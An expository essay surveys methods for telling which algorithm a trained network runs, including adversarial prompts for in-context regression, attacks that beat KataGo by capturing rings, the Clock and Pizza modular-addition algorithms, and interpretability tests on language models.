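Garg and colleagues, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), found that a trained transformer did about as well as least squares. With inputs of 20 numbers, least squares is exact after 20 pairs. The transformer's squared error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 scores 1. Akyürek and colleagues, in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, reported that trained networks closely matched gradient descent, least squares and ridge regression (least squares that favours small weights). Which of these a network matched best depended on its depth and on the noise in the data.

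These comparisons use answers to fairly ordinary prompts. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) also compared weights. They studied linear transformers, a simplified kind that omits the step that turns attention scores into shares adding up to one. They first derived by hand a set of weights that makes one layer perform exactly one gradient step. Then they trained a one-layer network from scratch, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the derived ones.

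The network's error rose quickly on inputs from a wider range than it was trained on. The error of gradient descent also rose quickly, because a step size that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones. When a network fails in the same way as the candidate algorithm, that is better evidence of a match than when both succeed, because many methods succeed. A later paper, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024), showed that no setting of a single linear layer does better on this task than one step of gradient descent.

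The evidence for deeper networks was weaker. Linear transformers with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues matched them to a variant, GD++, that also transforms the inputs at each step. Matching a five-layer network required tuning ten extra numbers, and the match was worse with standard attention. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a forum reply, expresses disappointment that the paper did not explain how GPT learns from a few examples, a question that experiments on these small regression networks do not settle.

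### Attacking linear and standard transformers

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) used targeted attacks to test both candidates. They trained one-layer linear transformers and standard GPT-2-style transformers with 2 to 16 layers and 1.7 to 12.7 million weights. All the models learned from prompts with 40 pairs, in which each input had 20 numbers.

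The researchers chose each target by mixing the right answer with the answer that an unrelated set of hidden weights would give. They then measured ground-truth error, the squared distance between the network's answer and the right one, and targeted attack error, the squared distance between its answer and the target. If the right answer is 6 and the target is 15, a network that answers 15 has a ground-truth error of 81 and a targeted attack error of 0. A network that answers −3 has the same ground-truth error, but its targeted attack error is 324. Both answers are wrong, but only the first is the one the candidate algorithm predicts. Almost any strange number in a prompt can raise the ground-truth error, so only a low targeted attack error counts as a match.

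Anwar and colleagues proved that changing a single pair can force a linear transformer to give any answer, at every stage of its training. When they applied the formula to trained linear transformers, the targeted error was close to zero for every target. This is a useful positive control because these networks were already known from their weights to perform a gradient step.

The same prompts raised the standard transformers' ground-truth error considerably, but the targeted error stayed large at every depth. The researchers conclude that standard transformers do not perform one step of gradient descent, which is surely right, but ordinary prompts were enough to show it. With 40 pairs and inputs of 20 numbers, the best possible single step has an error of about 0.34 on the scale used by Garg and colleagues, whose transformer reached 0.0006. Many gradient steps could reach that accuracy,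 but the formula for attacking one step does not test whether the transformers perform many.

### Attacks to and from least squares

Least squares is a more serious candidate for the standard transformers, because it fits their ordinary answers well. For this candidate, Anwar and colleagues found attacks by search instead of solving a formula, repeatedly adjusting a few numbers in the prompt to bring the answer closer to the target. They attacked least squares and the transformers separately, changing either three inputs or seven labels, and measured how much the transformers' answers differed from those of least squares on the resulting prompts.

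When the prompts came from attacks on the inputs of least squares, transformers of some depths gave answers similar to those of least squares. The 16-layer network always differed, and the 2-layer and 12-layer networks sometimes did. The disagreement was much larger when the prompts came from attacks on the inputs of transformers. In both cases, it grew as the attack's target moved away from the right answer. When the attacks were on labels, only the 12-layer and 16-layer networks disagreed more with least squares on prompts from attacks on transformers than on prompts from attacks on least squares.

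The researchers infer that transformers and least squares agree less well on unusual prompts, and that the transformers probably have weaknesses of their own.

Anwar and colleagues also attacked one transformer and gave the same prompts to another that differed only in its seed. With 3 or 6 layers, the attacks transferred well, moving the second network's output towards the target too. They transferred steadily less well in deeper networks. Attacks also transferred between small and medium networks of different depths, but attacks on large networks transferred poorly to networks of every size. The researchers suggest that large transformers may learn different algorithms from different seeds, even though they do equally well on ordinary prompts.

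In a further experiment, the researchers trained 8-layer networks on prompts with three altered pairs, and the networks also became more resistant to attacks that altered seven. Training against attacks on inputs reduced their accuracy on ordinary prompts very little. One altered label can force least squares to give any answer, so a network that truly resists such attacks is not running least squares.

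However, a failed search does not prove that a network resists such changes. The search often failed to move the least-squares prediction to a target *t* by changing one label, even though a simple formula gives the change needed. Least squares predicts a weighted sum of the labels, Σ *cᵢyᵢ*, so adding (*t* − prediction)/*cᵢ* to the label *yᵢ* reaches *t* if *cᵢ* is not zero.

### A different algorithm or imprecise arithmetic?

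An attack can also fail to transfer between two systems that run the same algorithm. Anwar and colleagues concede that their results don't settle whether the networks use different algorithms or the same one with different numerical details.

In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues trained transformers whose average squared error levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than that of gradient descent. The networks had trouble learning even to multiply numbers precisely. Suppose a network does run least squares, but with slightly faulty multiplication. A search for attacks on it will tend to find prompts on which the small errors add up to a large one. Because such an attack depends on the network's particular faults, it has no effect on an exact least-squares program or on another copy of the network with different faults.

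Attacks computed from least squares do not have this problem, because an exact program has no faults to exploit. They are therefore more informative, and their results were mixed, with some transformers staying close to least squares. This makes the evidence against least squares weaker than the poor transfer of attacks from transformers to least squares suggests. The same problem could affect the comparison between seeds, since all its attacks came from searches on the networks. Giving networks trained from different seeds the same prompts, computed from the least-squares formula, would be a fairer test of whether they share an algorithm.

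Small changes to the inputs can help distinguish the two explanations. In the prompt with (1, 2) and (−1, −2), moving the second input from −1 to −1.1 raises the prediction of one gradient step from 6 to 6.3 and lowers that of least squares to 5.7. Liu and colleagues' figure corresponds to a typical error of a few thousandths, too small to hide the 0.6 difference between these predictions. If a network follows least squares through small changes and departs from it only as the changes grow, it is probably approximating least squares over a limited range. If it responds differently even to small changes, it is using another method.

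As a second check, a tester could add errors to the arithmetic of a least-squares program, making them about as large as the network's errors. The tester would then search for attacks on this inexact program and try them on the exact one. If these attacks also failed to transfer, the poor transfer from transformers to least squares would be weak evidence about which algorithm the transformers learned.

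### Newer tests and newer candidates

*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) uses a test that needs no attack. The researchers trained transformers on inputs from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space, then tested them on inputs from the whole space. In a version with two numbers per input, the training inputs might all lie on one line, as (1, 1) and (−2, −2) do, and the test would add inputs such as (1, −1). Least squares works equally well in every direction once it has enough pairs, but the transformers failed when the inputs came from the whole space.

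This shows that the whole network does not compute least squares on those inputs, but the cause could be how it reads them. Training did not teach it to read the other ten directions, just as training does not teach a network to use positions beyond the longest training string. Hill and colleagues got very similar results when they instead restricted the hidden weights, with training inputs that covered every direction. A method that considers only the allowed weights needs 10 pairs to find the rule, whereas least squares needs 20, so training would favour the first method. The failure in that experiment is therefore better evidence of a different algorithm, though one that suited the training data.

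Another test can rule out both candidates. For both gradient descent from zero and least squares, doubling every label in the prompt exactly doubles the prediction, so a network that breaks this rule by a wide margin is running neither, regardless of the number of gradient steps. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment, which changed the distribution of the labels but kept the input statistics the same. This change should not have made gradient descent less accurate, but a 12-layer transformer became much less accurate. A network of another design, which the researchers applied repeatedly, had 10,000 times less error on the unfamiliar labels, so the transformer's failure was not inevitable for a trained network.

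Other researchers have proposed different algorithms. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) considers Newton's method, which takes the curvature of the error into account and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. Tests outside the training range showed that the paper's linear-attention networks had not learned the underlying linear function. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) extracted a method called EAGLE from linear transformers that had learned to fill in missing entries in tables of numbers. Like Newton's method, EAGLE converges very quickly.

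*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that outputs the least-squares answer without gradient steps, using a normalisation layer to do the division. According to the paper, the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent is still unclear. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives another construction that uses a masked form of linear attention. These constructions prove that a transformer could run the algorithm, but they don't show whether training produces one that does.

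Most of these candidates reach the same answer if they run for long enough, so ordinary prompts hardly distinguish them. They differ when the inputs barely vary in one direction. Suppose the average square of the inputs is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in a second. With a step size of 1, each gradient step removes only 1 percent of the remaining error in the second direction, so 89 percent of the original error is left after 12 steps. Newton's method, in its usual form for inverting a matrix, squares the fraction of error that remains at each step. Starting from 0.99, it leaves almost none after 12 steps. If a 12-layer network solves such a prompt, it is not taking one ordinary gradient step per layer.

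### Attacks found by search: the game of Go

In the automata experiments, a program proposed a candidate and then looked for counterexamples. When there is no candidate formula to test, a search can instead look for inputs on which the network fails, leaving people to work out why.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In this board game, two players take turns placing black and white stones. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A group with no liberties is captured, and a group that the opponent cannot capture is alive.

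The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, and adding a simple rule stopped that. The next one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

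KataGo normally examines many future positions before each move. The adversary won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough to beat the best human players, and 72 percent when it examined 10 million. Yet the adversary lost to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The original adversary also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained against.

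In a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an algorithm that would explain the failure. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. A natural way to count a group's liberties is therefore to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the total can keep going round, so that four liberties become eight and then twelve, and a doomed group looks safe. Wu estimated that large rings at risk of capture occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary games, too few to make the network learn a better method. He was more than 70 percent confident in the general explanation.

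The post's author had doubted that this was the full explanation, because KataGo can judge simpler surrounded groups. Wu answered with distinguishing inputs, which were positions he had edited to break the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded. KataGo no longer misjudged them. Wang and colleagues constructed similar pairs of positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring without affecting which groups were alive or the best move, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

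The edited positions show that the ring matters, but not that the network counts liberties twice. It might have learned to treat any large ring as safe. A tester could separate these explanations by using doomed rings with different numbers of liberties. KataGo should be more confident about rings with more liberties if the network counts them twice, but about equally confident if it treats any large ring as safe. Wang and colleagues also mention that ordinary code supplies KataGo's network with liberty counts, which makes it less clear what the network itself would be counting.

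They also looked inside the network and found that two or three channels at layer 26 (each a map with one number for every point on the board) changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. Earlier layers showed no comparable change. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken, the same kind of edit had no unusual effect on these channels. Training KataGo on ring positions also changed these channels. The researchers warn that the problem may start in an earlier layer and only show most strongly in these channels. The analysis also does not explain how the network decides whether a group is alive.

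Other work on Go networks does not fill this gap. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that, in a position with a circular pattern, a partly transformer-based network attended to the stones that survived to the end of the game. This shows which stones the network used, but not what it computed from them. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* studied how Leela Zero reads ladders (long zigzag chases across the board), not how it judges rings.

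### What the defences revealed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped beating the new versions when they searched ahead, but after further training the adversary won 47 percent of games against one of them, again by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's own training on ring positions, and another was nine rounds in which the adversary and KataGo took turns to train against each other. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The table shows how often an adversary trained against each defended program won when the program examined 65,536 positions per move:

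| Defence | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (version of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries won by capturing rings. Another exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. This adversary won 91 percent of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo, though that version used a much smaller search of 512 positions.

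The vision transformer's losses are evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, because a transformer does not need to pass counts from stone to stone. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and suspect self-play training instead. The other part of Wu's explanation, that rings were too rare in training, could still hold for both kinds of network. Their vulnerability to the same attack does not show that they judge groups in the same way, because each may have learned a different shortcut that works on ordinary groups and fails on rings.

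Over nine rounds of training, each new version of the defended network usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, then lost to a new one that changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against. A player who could count correctly around any ring would not need to learn each variation separately, so the network had probably learned to recognise particular kinds of ring.

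## When no input separates the candidates: evidence from inside the network

The tests so far all need an input on which the candidate algorithms give different answers. Some tasks have no such input. One is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which a network adds two whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. For example, 8 + 6 is 2 on a 12-hour clock.

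With a modulus of 59, the inputs are pairs of numbers from 0 to 58. All 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs are within the specification, and a tester can easily run the network on every one. The tester can't try a larger number because the network has no symbol for it. Two algorithms that add correctly give the same answers on all 3,481 pairs, so the tester can't use the network's answers to tell which one it learned.

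Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on this task can still learn different algorithms. They compared the "Clock", which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a trained network, with a new one they named the "Pizza".

### Two ways to add on a circle

Inside a network, a list of numbers called an embedding represents each input symbol. In both algorithms, the embedding of a number *t* contains the coordinates of a point on a circle:

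*E*(*t*) = (cos *wt*, sin *wt*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59

The whole number *k* is the frequency. If *k* is 1, the numbers from 0 to 58 sit in order around the circle. If *k* is 17, each number is 17 places further around than the one before. Because a full turn leads back to the start, numbers with the same remainder after division by 59 land on the same point.

The Clock adds the angles of the two inputs, as someone does who works out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. To do this with coordinates, a network has to multiply them:

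cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

A similar formula gives the sine. The logit for each possible answer *c* is then cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points:

(*E*(*a*) + *E*(*b*))/2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The line therefore identifies the answer, as if someone had cut the disc into slices and given each answer two opposite ones. This method needs only averages and absolute values, which a network's simplest layers compute easily. Its logit is

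|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor does not depend on *c*, so it scales all 59 logits equally and doesn't change which is highest. For a frequency of 1, the factor is |cos(π(*a* − *b*)/59)|, which is 1 when *a* = *b* but only about 0.03 when *a* − *b* = 29, because the two points are almost opposite and their midpoint is close to the centre. The correct answer's lead over the next number then shrinks from 0.0057 to 0.00015, so a slightly imprecise network might get the sum wrong even though an exact calculation would not.

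Trained networks avoid this weakness by using several frequencies and adding the logits. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks relied mainly on frequencies 3, 17 and 44. When *a* − *b* = 29, the factors for these frequencies are 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39, so the circles for 17 and 44 still give a clear answer.

### Gradients and logits

Zhong and colleagues examined two small transformers. One had ordinary attention, which allows a transformer to multiply its inputs. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally.

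"The Clock and the Pizza" first measures gradients, which show how much a logit changes when an embedding changes slightly. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. The Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, and the two gradients generally differ. The average similarity between the gradients was 99.4 percent in the network with fixed attention and 33.4 percent in the network with ordinary attention.

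The researchers also measured how much the logit of the correct answer depended on *a* − *b*. Their measure is 0 if the difference fully determines this logit and close to 1 if the difference has no influence. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17, as the Pizza's extra factor would suggest, and the other network scored 0.85.

Logits, the scores a network gives to possible answers, are part of its output, so a tester can read them without looking inside the network. Two algorithms that always choose the same answer can still give it different scores, which may let the tester tell them apart. The tester can't compare these scores if a service returns only the final answer.

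For each of the three main circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. Even a perfect Pizza would score about 80 percent on the Clock formula, because the two formulas share the factor cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), so the 75 percent is not a sign that the network was partly a Clock.

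Many networks fit neither description. Only 34 percent of the study's one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later study. When the researchers gradually varied the strength of attention, some networks seemed to be hybrids that used the Clock algorithm on some circles and the Pizza algorithm on others.

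### Embeddings that match no number

A tester can also bypass the input symbols and feed in embeddings that match none of the 59 numbers. These are out-of-specification inputs too, and they can separate algorithms that agree on every legal pair.

Zhong and colleagues removed everything from the embeddings except one circle. The network with fixed attention then got only 32.8 percent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts for an imprecise network. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on *a* − *b*. With three circles, the network with fixed attention got 91.4 percent of sums right, and the one with ordinary attention got 100 percent.

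Other artificial embeddings would make the two algorithms give different answers. Suppose the frequency is 1, the inputs are 0 and 20, and the tester doubles the length of the embedding for 0. The Clock's angles stay the same, so its answer is still 20. The Pizza's midpoint moves towards the longer embedding, and its answer changes to 10.

Such a result would need the same caution as an answer to an overlong number. The network never received a double-length embedding in training, and the change might disturb its attention as well as the step the tester wants to examine. Trying several lengths would help, because the Pizza formula predicts a particular answer for each.

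### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 challenge the idea that these networks learn different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

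The ordinary theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. This method does not work directly for 59, because 59 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors.

McCracken and colleagues found that networks use overlapping groups of numbers instead. The neighbours of 20 are 13 and 27 on the circle for frequency 17, and 0 and 40 on the circle for frequency 3. If one neuron is active for sums of 13, 20 and 27, and another for sums of 0, 20 and 40, both are active only for 20. Real groups are larger, so a network needs more frequencies to single out the answer. The researchers showed that the number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

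To test this account, they fitted each first-layer neuron with a formula made of one wave that depends on *a* and another that depends on *b*. The formula fitted well for networks with ordinary attention, with fixed attention and with no attention at all. In deeper layers of transformers, they also needed waves that depend on *a* + *b*.

They compare their procedure to breadth-first search, which explores a map by visiting all the nearest places before going further. Programmers can store the list of places still to visit in different ways, but most people would call every version the same algorithm. At this level of description, a network that multiplies and a network that averages both use overlapping groups to narrow down the answer.

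Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined Zhong and colleagues' published networks and found that first-layer activity in both designs formed a filled disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. The Clock, which adds the angles, would have produced a ring. They reached their conclusion after training 703 networks of each of four designs.

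McCracken and colleagues' claim is about the level of description, and it would hold even if some networks multiplied and others averaged. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim that the networks all start by adding embeddings or doing something closely related. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. A few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention carried a multiplied term, and the researchers describe attention there as a weak way of multiplying. They also report that neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always distinguishes the two designs. But gradient similarity still separated them fairly well, with a statistical distance of 0.78, compared with a maximum of 1.35 between any two of the four designs.

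Whether these networks share an algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail the description includes, as it does for the two versions of Euclid's method. The distinction between multiplying and averaging doesn't matter for knowing the network's answers to legal inputs, but it does matter for editing the embeddings or predicting the effect of noise in them, because the Pizza is weak at particular values of *a* − *b* and the Clock is not.

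### Watching how a network learns something new

Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, propose another way to separate algorithms that compute the same function. They train the network further on new tasks and compare how quickly it learns each one. It should learn a task faster if it can reuse most of its existing steps.

Their simplest example is the function 2*x* + 2. A network could double the input and then add 2, or add 1 and then double the result. Both give the same answer for every number. Changing the function to 4*x* + 2 requires one change to the first procedure, from doubling to multiplying by 4, but two changes to the second. For 4*x* + 4, it is the other way round:

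| Current procedure | To compute 4*x* + 2 | To compute 4*x* + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Double, then add 2 | Multiply by 4, then add 2 (one change) | Multiply by 4, then add 4 (two changes) |
| Add 1, then double | Add 0.5, then multiply by 4 (two changes) | Add 1, then multiply by 4 (one change) |

Morrison and colleagues trained 100 small networks on 2*x* + 2. They then trained each network further on six pairs of similar functions, restarting from the same point each time. If, in at least five pairs, a network was faster to learn the function that one procedure predicted, they attributed that procedure to the network. They classified 13 networks as doubling first and 54 as adding first, and left 33 unclassified.

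If each pair were a coin toss, a network would have only a 22 percent chance of meeting this standard, so 67 out of 100 is far too many for luck. But the pairs are so similar that a network that learns 4*x* + 4 faster than 4*x* + 2 for any reason will probably also learn 20*x* + 20 faster than 20*x* + 2. The result therefore shows that the networks consistently learn one kind of function faster, but not that the order of the steps is the reason. A shorter starting distance does not explain the difference, because most networks learned 4*x* + 4 faster even though 2*x* + 2 starts slightly further from it, on average, than from 4*x* + 2.

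Other methods could not reliably recover these categories. A network's accuracy, even on numbers well outside the training range, did not show which category it belonged to. Linear probes could read both *x* + 1 and 2*x* perfectly from every layer, but they would succeed whichever procedure the network used, because both quantities are linear functions of the input. Comparing the networks' weights gave only weak evidence.

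The researchers also tried the method on image classifiers. Each picture showed one of four shapes, and the correct label depended partly on which of two groups the shape belonged to. A network could detect a whole group or detect each shape separately. Networks with separate detectors should learn a new grouping quickly, since they can already tell the shapes apart. The method classified 29 of the 60 networks trained on flat shapes as detecting groups and 24 as detecting separate shapes. For three-dimensional shapes, the figures were 20 and 36.

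The main difficulty is that the method's result can depend on the training rule. The researchers built a network by hand whose parts double the input and then add 2. With ordinary gradient descent, it learned 4*x* + 2 faster than 4*x* + 4, so the method gave the expected result. With a training rule that also pulled the weights towards one another, the same network learned 4*x* + 4 faster, and the method attributed the other procedure to it.

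Morrison and colleagues see two possible responses. One is to trust the evidence from the network's parts and conclude that the method identified the wrong algorithm. The other is to define a network's algorithm by how it learns, which makes the algorithm depend on the training rule. This definition suits someone who plans to retrain the network. It is harder to accept as an account of what the network computes now, because changing the training rule does not alter any of the steps by which the network currently turns inputs into outputs. The method also requires a network that can still learn, and it might be impractical for large language models because of the additional training they would need.

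### Predicting an illusion

An account of a network's internal workings can also supply test inputs. If it is right, it should predict how the network responds to inputs that nobody has tried.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, made a prediction of this kind about how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the last one ends "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters so far, and adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model receives only a sequence of tokens and can't see the line as a person would, so it has to keep count of the characters.

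The researchers found that attention heads in the early layers compute the count by attending to the last line break. The model stores the count as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional subspace of its activations. When they replaced the activations in this subspace with their average for a different count, the model's line break prediction changed.

They then looked at what the same heads do in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place where a new count might sensibly begin, and some of the heads attend to that marker as well as to line breaks. This suggested that "@@" might disturb the count in ordinary prose, so the researchers put it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Inserting "@@" also caused errors when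 they asked the model directly to compare two lengths.

Any strange characters might have disrupted the prediction, so the researchers tried 180 other two-character sequences in the same positions. Most had only a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly from code, such as ">>" and "}}". Sequences that received more of the heads' attention also tended to have a larger effect.

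This is good evidence for the account, because nothing about the model's ordinary behaviour would have led a tester to try "@@". But the account predicted only that the count would be disrupted, not how. If the heads restart the count at "@@", the model should estimate more remaining space when the marker is near the end of the line than when it is near the beginning.

The description of the curve may also be accurate only for familiar line lengths. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, accounted for 69 percent of the variation in a model's internal count for lines of 20 to 150 characters. When the range extended to 300 characters, the figure dropped to 18 percent. Removing the helix had little effect on line breaks at ordinary widths but caused larger errors in wider text.

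### Predicting errors

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model's internal features can predict when it will get an unfamiliar question wrong. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. In one, the model must say whether an item's price is between two limits. The candidate algorithm compares the price with each limit and answers yes if the price passes both comparisons.

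The researchers located the result of a comparison inside the model with interventions, in which they copied part of its activity from one question to another and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicts. They called such features causal because changing them changes the answer. Their most successful prediction method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a new question and copy the activity that should hold the result of the comparison.
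2. Insert this activity into the model while it answers several familiar questions.
3. If the answers to those questions change as the algorithm predicts, expect the answer to the new question to be right. Otherwise, expect an error.

The researchers tested the method on altered questions, for example with a lira sign in place of a dollar sign, that a model using the candidate algorithm should still get right. They scored it with the ranking measure that Li and colleagues used for the bracket networks, on which guessing gives 0.5. The alternative in this table is the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer:

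| Change to the questions | Causal features | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New currency format in price questions | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Distracting text in multiple-choice questions | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Greater length in an instruction-following task | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Causal features gave the best predictions in 8 of the 10 altered settings. They did best on tasks with a clear algorithm. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, whose subjects range from international law to abstract algebra, they predicted no better than confidence did. Huang and colleagues think this is because such questions share little except their format, so the candidate algorithm describes only a small part of what the model does.

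The method predicts that an answer will be wrong, but not which wrong answer the network will give. This makes it useful for catching errors but a weaker test of an algorithm than a targeted attack.

### Explanations that fail on other inputs

Earlier work had shown that an explanation can fit a network's ordinary behaviour very well and still mislead. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the type of the next closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Researchers often simplify a network's internal activity to make it easier to understand, for example by keeping only the few dimensions that vary most. Friedman and colleagues compared the simplified networks' predictions with those of the originals.

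A simplified network that kept only four dimensions in one layer's attention mechanism matched nearly 100 percent of the original network's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so someone who trusted the simplified network would have wrongly expected the original to fail.

Another simplification was misleading in the opposite direction, making the original network look more capable than it was. Friedman and colleagues made the network draw only on the earlier bracket with the highest attention score. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on strings nested more than 10 deep.

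In larger networks trained on Java programs, simplified attention heads were likewise less faithful on code in other languages. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names, which depend on exact rules, than for spaces and standard keywords.

Explanations can fail on ordinary inputs too. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits, each of which was supposed to explain how a language model performs one task. They kept the circuit's activity and replaced that of the rest of the model with activity from a different input. If the circuit explains the behaviour, the output should hardly change. Earlier evaluations had mostly looked at the average result. The two researchers tried a million combinations of inputs for each task and examined the worst cases:

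- One circuit completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", for which the answer is "Mary". Its worst failures often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts.
- Another predicts the next parameter to describe in the documentation of a computer program. In many of its worst cases, it predicted "file", a name that appeared only in the replacement input.
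- The third completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. It held up well, and in its ten worst cases it still gave the same most likely answer as the full model.

These tests were harsher than the original ones because the researchers let the replacement input differ in more ways, including the place and the object. Even so, averaging over many inputs had hidden the patterns in the failures, as a held-out test score can.

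### Several explanations of one network

A network may also have more than one explanation that passes every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) studied very small networks trained on logical functions, so the researchers could search for all possible explanations. One way to compute "exactly one of *A* and *B* is true" is to check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for *A* without *B*, then for *B* without *A*.

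Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the intervention test perfectly. For each algorithm, whenever the researchers took the activity that supposedly held an intermediate result and copied it from the network's run on one input into its run on another, the output changed exactly as it would if the network used that algorithm. One algorithm could also match several parts of the same network equally well.

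This study did not include large networks, so it is unclear whether they have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternatives in language models from three families. For each question, it tested every possible subset of the neurons that an explanation would normally name. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. An explanation may therefore be closer to unique for a model's most confident answers.

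### Interventions or predictions?

Researchers disagree about how to judge an explanation of a network's internal workings. One standard is whether an intervention, a change to part of the network, alters the output as the explanation implies. The other is whether the explanation can be used to predict the network's answers to new inputs.

The main argument for interventions is that a feature can predict behaviour without causing it. The attention heads that Li and colleagues studied helped predict which networks would follow the nesting rule, but flattening those heads sometimes made networks follow the rule more strongly. Prediction alone would have suggested that the heads were part of the mechanism. Predicting final answers also cannot distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because both always give the same answers.

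Supporters of prediction can point to Méloux and colleagues' networks, in which contradictory explanations all passed the intervention test. Interventions can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, so its response may not reveal how it normally works. Researchers usually run interventions on familiar inputs, where Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks also looked accurate. An explanation merely fitted to known results is less likely to predict correctly what a network does on unfamiliar inputs.

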